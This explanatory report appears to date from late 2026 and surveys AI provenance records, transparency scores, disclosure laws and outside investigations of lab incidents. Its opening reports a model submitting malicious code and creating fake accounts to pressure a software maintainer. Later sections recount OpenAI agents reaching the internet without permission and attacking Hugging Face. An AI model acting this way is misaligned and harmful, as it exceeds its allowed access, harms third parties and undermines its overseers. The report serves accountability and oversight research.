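Claude Mythos 5 also acted against outsiders in tests run by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI (2026) describes the worst case as an attempted supply-chain attack in which the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in 9 of the 43 test runs. These tests had internet access by design, unlike those in the other Claude incidents.

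AISI and Anthropic investigated separately and both published on 23 October. AISI says that no real-world harm resulted, while Anthropic says that the actions affected real people and organisations. Both can be true, since a maintainer who has to deal with fake accounts is affected even if the attack fails. Both investigators had a stake in the findings, because AISI had run the tests and left the internet connected, and Anthropic had made the model. But each also had reason to look closely at the other's part in the incident, a check that a developer's internal inquiry lacks. According to Anthropic's announcement, METR's investigation covers only the other four incidents.

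## What surveys of datasets, model repositories and labs find

The incidents of 2026 put a few well-funded developers under close inspection. To find out what people ordinarily record, researchers have surveyed thousands of datasets, nearly two million models and the public documents of the largest companies. Nearly all of these surveys count what publishers disclose, so the results can leave out good records that were kept private and include public records that are false.

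### Where datasets come from

The Data Provenance Initiative, a volunteer research group, published a large audit of training data in October 2023. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (2023) covers 44 popular collections, which contain 1,858 fine-tuning datasets. Annotators used software and guidance from legal and AI experts to trace each dataset's sources, licence and conditions of use. According to *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026), the audit found that many datasets had no explicit licence documentation, and that some carried a permissive licence (one that allows almost any reuse on light conditions, such as MIT or Apache 2.0) that did not fit their sources.

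Errors of this kind spread easily. Suppose a website allows only non-commercial use of its exam questions. Someone downloads them, tidies the formatting and uploads the result under the MIT licence. A company that later merges this dataset with five others sees only the MIT licence, and the website may no longer be credited.

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RLVR Datasets and Where to Find Them*, measured how far such copying has gone in datasets for reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, mostly mathematics. They reconstructed the missing attributions in three steps:

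1. They hashed every question and went through the datasets in order of release, noting where each hash first appeared.
2. For questions without an exact match, a program searched for others with a similar meaning, and a person checked each proposed match.
3. If more than 1% of the questions remained unmatched, the researchers looked for a source they had missed, added it and started again.

Huang and colleagues traced more than 99.7% of 1.45 million questions to 20 original sources. Most of the datasets were variants of the same few and added little new material. They call many of the datasets "openly-closed" because anyone can download the data but nobody can see where it came from. Their method finds a question's earliest appearance among the datasets they collected, which may not be its true origin.

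The copying also spreads test questions. Huang and colleagues found 36,148 items in the datasets that closely matched questions from 14 mathematics tests. Some datasets included whole collections published for testing models, and many other items differed from the test question only in formatting. The count includes only items that were at least 90% similar to a test question, and many more were around 80% similar. Marin's engineers could trace their contamination to one file, but a team that trains on one of these datasets may have test questions scattered through it without a recognisable name.

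### Consent from website owners

Website owners can use a robots.txt file to ask automated crawlers to stay away from some or all pages. The Data Provenance Initiative later examined these files for the sites behind several large text collections. *terms.txt* (2026) reports that almost no sites restricted AI crawlers in April 2023, but that a year later restrictions covered more than 5% of the tokens in the collections and more than a quarter of those from the most actively maintained sites. It also reports that terms of service restricted 45% of C4, a widely used collection of web text, and often contradicted the same site's robots.txt.

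A dataset therefore needs a record of what each site's rules were on the day of the crawl. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025) shows why, using CommonPool, a dataset of images and captions drawn from the web archive Common Crawl. For one part of CommonPool, the researchers tried to fetch the current robots.txt from 96,436 web hosts and succeeded for 81,273. Many of these hosts now block Common Crawl's crawler. Because Common Crawl obeys such requests, the researchers suspect that the owners added the block after Common Crawl had archived their pages. Someone who downloads CommonPool's images today uses a different crawler, which that block doesn't cover.

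A robots.txt file is weak evidence of consent, even when its date is known, because the owner of a site with no restrictions may be happy to contribute or may never have heard of the file.

### Two standards for describing datasets

Publishers can record a dataset's origin with either of two recent standards. Croissant, which the industry consortium MLCommons released in 2024, is a machine-readable description that accompanies a dataset. It gives the name, creator and licence, lists the files with their hashes, and describes how the records are arranged and what each field means, for example which records are for training and which for testing.

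Hugging Face and other repositories generate Croissant descriptions automatically, so hundreds of thousands of datasets have one. That figure doesn't measure how many datasets are well documented. A program can list a dataset's files and columns, but the uploader has to state where the data came from, such as a mathematics competition. If the uploader left the licence blank, it will be blank in the Croissant description too.

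The Data and Trust Alliance, a group of large companies, published its own standard in 2024, mainly for data that businesses buy and exchange. Its fields, grouped under source, provenance and use, cover who issued the dataset, which earlier datasets it came from, when and how it was collected, where to find proof of consent, and which uses the licence permits. An honest entry in the field for earlier datasets would have spared Huang and colleagues much of their investigation. Apparently no one has published a count of how many datasets carry this information.

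### What model pages record

Hugging Face lets uploaders tag a model with its base model and training datasets. Jewitt and colleagues collected the tags of all 1,922,385 models on the site on 8 August 2025. They kept the 148,729 models that at least one user had "liked" and added those models' listed ancestors. They could link only 26% of this group to a dataset, directly or through an ancestor. About 19% of the dataset names that uploaders had entered did not identify a dataset on the site, often because the name was incomplete.

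Every model has training data somewhere in its history, so the tags of the other 74% are incomplete or unclear. Some uploaders describe the data elsewhere. For *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), four annotators worked out the origins and training methods of models on the site, and often had to consult papers and code repositories as well as the models' own pages.

Popular models generally have better documentation. *Learning From the Best* (2026) cites a study that rated model cards, the descriptions on models' pages, from 0 to 5. The 1,000 most downloaded models scored higher than the 1,000 least downloaded.

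In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) used the tags to build family trees for 1.86 million models. The tree for IBM's Granite 3.1, for example, has 147 members over five generations. The study found a card for 67% of all models, with a median length of 238 words. An older study found cards for 44%, but it used a different sample, so the two figures don't establish a trend.

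A derived model's card tends to contain less information than its parent's. It is about half as long on average, and about 30% of the cards for derived models contain a phrase such as "automatically generated". A short card can be adequate if it links to a thorough one for the parent. But the parent's card can't describe data that someone added later, which an investigator would need to explain a new behaviour.

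Licences also differed in 15% of 320,065 pairs of parent and fine-tuned child models, and the child's was usually more permissive. Models under Google's Gemma licence are typical. The licence forbids certain uses and requires anyone who passes on a derived model to include the agreement. When a child of one of these models has a different licence, it is most often Apache 2.0 or MIT, neither of which contains these restrictions. Some changes may be legitimate, for instance if the parent's owner gave permission, but a user who sees only the child's licence tag cannot tell.

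### What reaches the finished application

Permissive licences normally require anyone who redistributes the work to include the licence text and keep the copyright notice, which is one of the few marks of origin that travel with the files. To test whether people comply, Jewitt and colleagues traced 28,724 chains from a dataset on Hugging Face, through a model trained on it, to an application on GitHub. Every dataset, model and application in these chains was labelled as having a permissive licence. The researchers then used a program to search the files for the licence text and the copyright notice.

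| Stage | Number examined | Had both the licence text and a copyright notice |
|---|---|---|
| Datasets | 1,015 | 2.3% |
| Models | 4,077 | 3.2% |
| Applications | 16,408 | 74.2% |

Most models and applications also dropped the notices they should have carried over. Of the models trained on a dataset that came with the proper documents, 28% kept the dataset's notice. Of the applications that used a model with the proper documents, only 6% kept the model's notice. These two percentages are much less certain than the low rates in the table, because so few datasets and models had the documents (about 23 and 130, by the table's rates). The table's rates are probably higher than those for the whole site, because the sample left out models with no likes, models with no listed dataset and applications with no stars from other users.

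None of these studies counted signed model files, and there appears to be no published signing rate for Hugging Face. The studies also rely on what uploaders declare, so they record a fine-tuned model as having no parent if its maker hides its origin. Researchers could estimate how common this is by running descent tests on a random sample of models with no declared parent.

### What the largest companies disclose

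The most detailed survey of commercial developers is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores companies on 100 yes-or-no items about their main foundation model, a model that other products build on. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, December 2025) is the third edition and covers 13 companies and the models they offered in about May 2025. Seven companies wrote reports on their own practices, and the researchers compiled reports for the other six from public documents. Two people scored each item independently and agreed 89% of the time. The companies could then dispute their scores.

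The table gives the total scores and the share of items each company satisfied in the four areas closest to provenance. "Data sources" covers how the company obtained its data, and "data contents" covers the data's size, make-up and availability. "Model information" includes the model's architecture and any earlier models it is based on.

| Company | Total out of 100 | Data sources | Data contents | Computing | Model information |
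|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Writer | 72 | 58% | 40% | 100% | 75% |
| AI21 Labs | 66 | 92% | 0% | 22% | 75% |
| Anthropic | 46 | 25% | 0% | 0% | 25% |
| Google | 41 | 33% | 0% | 11% | 0% |
| Amazon | 39 | 17% | 0% | 11% | 0% |
| OpenAI | 35 | 8% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek | 32 | 17% | 20% | 44% | 75% |
| Meta | 31 | 33% | 20% | 22% | 75% |
| Alibaba | 26 | 17% | 20% | 11% | 75% |
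| Mistral | 18 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Midjourney | 14 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| xAI | 14 | 0% | 0% | 11% | 0% |

The average total was 41. (The paper's text also gives 43 for Anthropic and 28 for Meta, but only the figures above fit that average.) Companies did worst on what goes into a model. Of the 34 items on data, computing and training methods, they satisfied about nine on average. The individual items show where an outside investigator would get stuck:

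| Item | Companies that disclosed it, out of 13 |
|---|---|
| A log of changes to the model | 13 |
| Who supplied the computing | 9 |
| Which earlier models it derives from | 7 |
| Size of the training data | 5 |
| Computing used in the final training run | 2 |
| Energy used in the final training run | 2 |
| Main sources of licensed data | 1 |
| Code to train and run the model | 1 |
| Overlap between the training data and the test questions | 0 |

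The item on earlier models includes any teacher used for distillation, so nearly half the companies did not disclose enough for an outsider to know whose outputs had shaped their models. The last row shows that none of the 13 published the check that would reveal contamination like Marin's.

The index's criteria are easier to meet than these tables suggest. A company has to disclose only the five largest sources of each kind of data. It can also earn a point by explaining that a supplier holds the information and naming the supplier.

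### Scores over three editions

The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 41 in 2025. Changes in the index could explain much of the latest fall. Only 9 of the 100 items stayed the same and 55 were new, several standards became stricter, and Alibaba, DeepSeek, xAI and Midjourney were included for the first time. Fewer companies wrote their own reports, too. Those that did scored about twice as high as those whose reports the researchers wrote, partly because they could release information that outsiders could not have found.

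But some of the decline is real. Of the nine companies scored in both years, seven had lower scores, including Meta (from 60 to 31) and Mistral (from 55 to 18). IBM rose from 64 to 95 and Writer from 56 to 72. Wan and colleagues also list facts that companies used to publish. AI21 Labs had given the size of its training data as 1.2 trillion tokens but no longer gives a figure. OpenAI no longer names Microsoft Azure as its computing supplier. Meta had disclosed the type and number of its chips, but for its newer model it gave only the type and the total hours of use.

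Some of the missing information may have been public but hard to find. For the six companies without their own reports, the researchers had an AI agent search the same kinds of sources as the human team. The agent found additional information on 8 to 17 items per company, and the human team found information on 4 to 16 items that the agent had missed. The final reports combined both searches.

### Public documents and private records

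A low score is weak evidence of how well a company can trace its own models. OpenAI satisfied no items on computing, data contents or model information, yet its private records were detailed enough for it to scan past training runs for graders that had seen the model's reasoning. Some companies near the bottom may have equally good records or hardly any, and the index can't show which.

A point on an index also doesn't prove that a disclosure is true. For example, the test of training order suggests that Pythia's developers named the wrong version of their training dataset. An index based on documents would still have given them credit for naming their data.

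Fully open developers make such errors easier to find. The index excludes non-profits, so it does not score Ai2, but Ai2's public records for Olmo 3 cover most of the information that only IBM or Writer disclosed among the 13 companies. Ai2's records also have flaws, such as the mismatched hashes for OLMo 2. Outsiders found that mismatch because they had both sets of files, and they could not have checked a closed model for the same mistake.

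Publishing the weights alone does not bring this benefit. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta released the weights of their models in the index but still scored between 26 and 32. In August 2026, Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases for *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) and found that none included the account of the training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires.

### Training summaries under EU law

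Since August 2025, the EU AI Act has required developers who release a general-purpose model to publish a summary of its training data on an official form. Models already on the market have until August 2027. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, searched for these summaries in January 2026 and found four, from Hugging Face, the Swiss AI Initiative, the Polish project SpeakLeash and the company Bria AI. They found none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI, although many major developers had released updated models since the form appeared. The law did not allow penalties until 2 August 2026, so more companies may have complied since the search.

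Blankvoort and colleagues graded the four documents, and a similar one for Microsoft's Phi-4, against 242 criteria. The Swiss summary for the Apertus models did best, with 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness. Microsoft's scored 33% and 25%. Where the form asks about public data, Microsoft stated that it follows the laws on personal information. The researchers were unsure whether Microsoft had meant the document to fulfil the legal requirement.

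A summary can get a high grade with little detail. Bria scored 87% and 95%, but it reported using only licensed data, and the form has relatively few questions about such data. The form also leaves gaps in a model's lineage. Hugging Face had built its model on an earlier one, and its summary gave no details of the earlier model's data. The researchers did not deduct points for this, because the law may not have required a summary for the earlier model.

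### Research on models in production

Public documents contain little about how companies handle models in daily use. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, November 2026) reviews research on tools for monitoring, auditing and tracing such models. It covers 29 studies selected from 2,590 records in six databases, and 15 more found through citations and recent conferences.

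By the review's count, 34 of the 44 studies deal with deploying a model, but only 11 deal with collecting data and one with labelling it. Few focus mainly on traceability. One of these describes a system that links datasets, code, settings and weights through a Merkle structure, and another describes a system that records who labelled each example. Nirujan and colleagues observe that most tools cover one part of a model's life and rarely connect with the rest. For instance, a monitor might detect that a model's answers have got worse without showing which version of the data was used to train the model or who approved the model.

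Many of the studies describe designs or prototypes, and few demonstrate long-term use in production. The review is therefore better evidence of what researchers have built than of what companies use. Choosing the studies also took a good deal of judgement. Two reviewers independently decided which full papers to include, and their agreement was 0.28 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They settled their differences by discussion.

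Mukhopadhyay and Nalla's replay of public projects is one of the few direct measurements of working projects. A comparable study inside companies would need access to private code and logs, the kind of access METR's investigators had for a single incident.

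## Why tracing tools differ between labs

What a company publishes depends on its ability to trace its models and its willingness to share the results. OpenAI could scan its past training runs for exposed reasoning, yet it publishes almost nothing about its data or computing. Anthropic publicly described the same kind of fault, but only after two affected models had reached users. A disclosure law could make OpenAI publish more, but it would not have revealed a fault that Anthropic's own staff had missed.

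Companies and their critics give several reasons for these gaps, including trade secrets, security, lawsuits, cost, haste and poor coordination. Nobody has tested these explanations directly, but they lead to different predictions, so the known cases are evidence for or against them.

### Trade secrets and security

If companies mainly want to protect trade secrets, we would expect them to show evidence to outsiders who agree to keep it confidential, and to withhold whatever a rival could copy. OpenAI did roughly this after the attack on Hugging Face. It let the investigators read the agents' original reasoning but allowed only thirty quotations. METR reports that OpenAI also removed some figures to protect its intellectual property. It also removed part of a name that one agent had chosen for itself, which appears in the report as "[big]". A rival could train its own model on long passages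 of raw reasoning, and some of the removed figures might show how much computing OpenAI uses for a task.

In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave outside evaluators access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. But all four had disclosed little or nothing to the public about their computing. In December 2025, xAI sued to block AB 2013, a California law that requires developers to publish a summary of their training datasets, arguing that the law would force it to give away trade secrets.

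But secrecy of this kind doesn't explain every omission. None of the 13 companies in the transparency index published the overlap between its training data and the test questions. A rival could learn very little from that figure, though publishing it might embarrass the company.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also gives security as a reason, since some information could help malicious actors. Security does not seem to be the main concern, because Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta published the weights of their models in the index but disclosed little about the data, even though a list of data sources would be far less useful to an attacker than the weights. Security is a more convincing reason for particular refusals. For example, OpenAI encrypted the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, which was a reasonable precaution but prevented the investigators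 from re-running the agents' decisions.

### Lawsuits over training data

A company's records of its training data can become evidence against it. Meta's February 2023 paper on its first Llama model listed the training data, including Books3, a collection of pirated books. Authors who sued Meta that July cited the paper in their complaint. Meta's paper on Llama 2, published less than two weeks later, described the data only as a new mix from publicly available sources. The lawsuit came too late to explain the change, but Meta may have already anticipated the legal risk.

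In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup ruled in June 2025 that training on the authors' books was fair use, but that Anthropic was not entitled to build a permanent library from pirated copies, of which it had downloaded more than seven million. The company agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 books, so which files it had downloaded mattered a great deal.

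Activity logs carry a similar risk. In May 2025 a magistrate judge in the *New York Times*'s suit against OpenAI ordered the company to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted. That requirement ended in September, but she later ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. A district judge upheld the handover order in January 2026.

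Companies therefore have a motive to publish less and perhaps to keep fewer records. But lawsuits do not seem to be the main reason for secrecy. If they were, companies should disclose more about computing, which raises no copyright problem, than about where their data came from. In the index, Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba all disclosed a smaller share of the items on computing than of those on data sources.

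Keeping no records is also risky. OpenAI deleted two datasets of books in 2022, and authors suing the company have since sought its internal messages about why it did so. A developer with complete records can at least show that a particular book was not in its data.

### Cost, haste and divided responsibility

Cost explains why nobody has proved a frontier training run, but it is a weaker excuse for poor records. At an assumed price of $20 per terabyte per month, storing the 700 TB of checkpoints in the earlier example for a year would cost $168,000. Training the largest Olmo 3 model, which is less than half the size of the model in that example, cost about $2.75 million in computing. Checking for exposed reasoning would have cost even less than storage, if Redwood's estimate of a couple of weeks' work is right.

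Companies in a hurry might release models with faults they know about. Anthropic released Opus 4.7, which had the same fault as Mythos Preview, nine days after disclosing that fault. Retraining would have delayed the release, but Anthropic may have thought the fault too minor to justify a delay. Redwood Research notes that Anthropic's case that its models were safe did not rely much on readable reasoning, so protecting the reasoning was not a top priority. Redwood believes Anthropic takes more care over the parts of its safety plan it considers central. If so, what a company can trace depends partly on which evidence it expects to need.

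Divided responsibility fits the known faults better than cost does. It is also Redwood's guess about Anthropic, where many teams may have been building training environments in parallel. Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, describe missed warnings at OpenAI that suggest a similar weakness:

- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission.
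- On 27 June, another team followed up an automatic security alert and found activity linked to the test and the message board.
- In early July, an outage on the message board led OpenAI to open a security incident.
- On 11 July, the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI needed about another week to work out what was happening.

OpenAI had evidence at every stage, so more logging alone would probably not have helped. Someone had to connect one team's observation with another's. Anthropic's engineers had the same difficulty with the server bugs of 2025. Poor coordination can explain why rich companies miss faults that would cost little to find, but not why a company withholds something it has already found.

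### Why open developers publish more

Ai2 and Marin train models partly so that other people can study how training works, and they publish their records for the same reason. They also have less to lose if someone copies their methods. For these reasons, Marin described its own contaminated run in detail, and Ai2 built a tool that lets anyone search Olmo's training data.

For-profit developers can also be open about their records. IBM sells its models and scored 95 out of 100 in the index, perhaps because many of its customers are businesses that have to satisfy their own auditors. A developer with good intentions can still have flawed records, as the mismatched hashes for OLMo 2 showed.

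### What the law requires

The main laws and agreements differ in whether they make developers keep evidence, publish it or show it to an official.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | In application since 2 August 2025, with fines possible since 2 August 2026 | Keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of training data |
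| California's SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model, and report critical safety incidents |
| New York's RAISE Act | Signed in December 2025 and due to take effect on 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and report safety incidents within 72 hours |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Signed on 29 September 2026; voluntary | Form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December |

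The EU rules do the most to make developers keep records. Developers must document the training method, the origin of the data and the computing power used, and the European Commission can demand to see this documentation. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of free, open-source models are exempt from keeping this documentation unless the model is powerful enough to pose a systemic risk, but they must still publish a summary of their training data.

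That summary limits what companies must disclose, to protect trade secrets. On the official form, larger companies list the top 10% of the web domains they collected text from, ranked by the amount of content taken. A newspaper could learn from the list that a company had copied its site, but not which articles the company used.

SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its strictest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Developers may redact trade secrets and security details from the documents they publish. They must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted versions for five years. They normally have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The public will see only anonymised totals. The law's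 definition of a critical safety incident mainly covers physical harm, catastrophic risk and models that deceive their developers, so an accidentally exposed chain of thought would probably not count.

OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* in response to SB 53, and the framework also refers to the EU's code of practice, CIO Dive reported. The framework applies OpenAI's risk process to models released to customers, but to internal models only "in some cases", where the concern is that a model might get around oversight. The research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was internal.

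New York's RAISE Act gives developers less time to report an incident than California's SB 53 does, and it creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Neither law requires developers to publish what they trained on, which California addresses in a separate law, AB 2013.

The Accord has the nearest deadlines. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December, a month before minimum standards for internal controls are due on 31 January 2027. The Accord is voluntary, so a company that misses the December deadline would not be breaking the law.

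### What outsiders may see and publish

Until recently, outside evaluators mostly tested nearly finished models shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model, and testers can't examine those procedures by prompting the finished model.

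The older contracts also gave evaluators little freedom to publish. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes contract excerpts that required testers to get written approval before publishing anything and classed both the outputs of unreleased models and the terms of the agreement as confidential. OpenAI said it reviewed publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and never made payment depend on the results.

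In October 2026 Anthropic announced much wider access for METR. Six METR employees received company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). A Ukrainian news report, Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026), quotes the terms. The team can use roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. Anthropic cannot veto a report and can require redactions only in narrow categories set in advance, such as customers' data, legally privileged material and model architectures. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

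METR's assessment of AI-driven research at Anthropic came out three weeks later under more restrictive terms. METR states that Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and Anthropic redacted the assessment heavily, as described earlier. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether the findings depended on the redacted material, so readers could see where the argument relied on evidence they couldn't check.

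OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised similar access on 12 September. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The details below come from that announcement, the assessors' statements and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

| Assessor at OpenAI | What it may examine | What it may publish |
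|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring records, over four months | Two reports; OpenAI may ask for redactions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
| METR | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Its findings, subject to redactions and requests for delay |
| Transluce | A handful of models, with selected alignment tests, many transcripts and safety documents, over six weeks | A report on released models only |
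| Goodfire | The internals of models, to monitor and debug training | Lessons and findings as the work progresses, though its main readers are OpenAI's own researchers |

Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI approves its staff. OpenAI can also refuse requests for more evidence, but Transluce can publish a list of those it refused and explain how the refusals affected its conclusions. The full findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. If Transluce found a serious fault in a model like the one behind the Hugging Face attack, it could tell the committee but not publish the result, because OpenAI used that model only internally.

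Labs can also restrict auditors' conversations with staff. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), a team of six from Apollo will work at OpenAI but can talk freely only to employees OpenAI has approved. If an engineer tells the team that a monitor was switched off for a week, the team can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or the team establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, the team can report the refusal and explain how it limits their conclusions.

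NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale. She objects that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees. She argues that staff help evaluators find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

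Transcripts can show what an agent did, but the missed warnings in May and June were failures of communication between people. The restriction on Slack would make such failures much harder to trace, because an assessor could not read messages between teams.

Outsiders also differ in how independent they are. Mowshowitz welcomes Goodfire's help but thinks its role looks much like contract work. He credits OpenAI for choosing credible partners when nobody had forced it to, but argues that the programme falls short of Altman's pledge. OpenAI says the programme fulfils its commitments under the Accord, which are weaker than Altman's pledge, and Mowshowitz finds this plausible.

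Delaying publication is easier to defend than banning it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI's principles for assessors include time to fix problems before anyone publishes them. Security researchers often follow the same practice, because an unfixed flaw can help attackers. There seems to be less reason to delay a finding about faulty training, unless it reveals a way to misuse the model.

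### Should investigations be compulsory?

All these arrangements depend on the company's consent. Jackson and Ford point out that OpenAI, which had a large stake in the outcome, chose who investigated the Hugging Face attack and what they saw. One of the three investigators, Ajeya Cotra of METR, has said that the public should not have to rely on companies to invite outsiders or share data voluntarily.

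The usual model for an alternative is the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air accidents. It can compel witnesses and documents, and it decides for itself what to examine. It establishes the probable cause and makes recommendations, but it cannot fine an airline or change the rules. A similar body for AI could have examined the events of May, the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and its planned remedies, which OpenAI's terms excluded.

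Some aviation safeguards would also address companies' objections. US law keeps the National Transportation Safety Board's reports out of lawsuits for damages, so that its findings are used to prevent accidents rather than to win compensation. The board doesn't release cockpit voice recordings, but it can publish transcripts of the relevant parts. An AI investigator could likewise publish only the passages of raw reasoning that explain an incident, without giving competitors thousands of pages to train their models on.

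Secrecy would still be harder to manage than in aviation. An investigator might need to run an unreleased model or search its training data, and if a government held a copy, thieves could target that too. Working on the developer's premises reduces that risk but gives the developer more control over the conditions of the investigation. National-security officials might also keep findings secret for reasons of their own.

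Another worry is capture, in which investigators come to serve the industry they examine. Few people can analyse a frontier training run, and many of them have worked for the companies or hope to. Air-accident investigators face a similar problem because they rely on manufacturers for technical help. Barring staff from moving between investigator and company for a set period would help, but it would also shrink a small pool of experts. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, has stressed that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access, and legal powers would not provide the expertise or the tests. Jackson and Ford, who criticise the voluntary system, also warn that government control has many potential pitfalls.

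Requiring companies to disclose information might also discourage them from looking for problems. METR raises this possibility in a preliminary note on what developers should share, according to PulseAugur's *METR proposes greater transparency in frontier AI model development and risks*. METR suggests sharing the most sensitive information only with governments, outside researchers or trusted intermediaries. Voluntary reporting has a similar drawback, because a company that searches its records and reports an incident attracts scrutiny that a less careful rival avoids. Anthropic found its four incidents only because it went back through old transcripts.

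A duty to report incidents removes part of that advantage, but developers cannot report an incident that nobody noticed. An aircraft crash is hard to hide, whereas the only evidence of an agent's break-in may be in its developer's files. Without a duty to keep records, the companies with the poorest records would have the least to hand over to a compulsory investigator. Developers would therefore also have to keep transcripts, graders and key checkpoints for a fixed period and search them for serious incidents.
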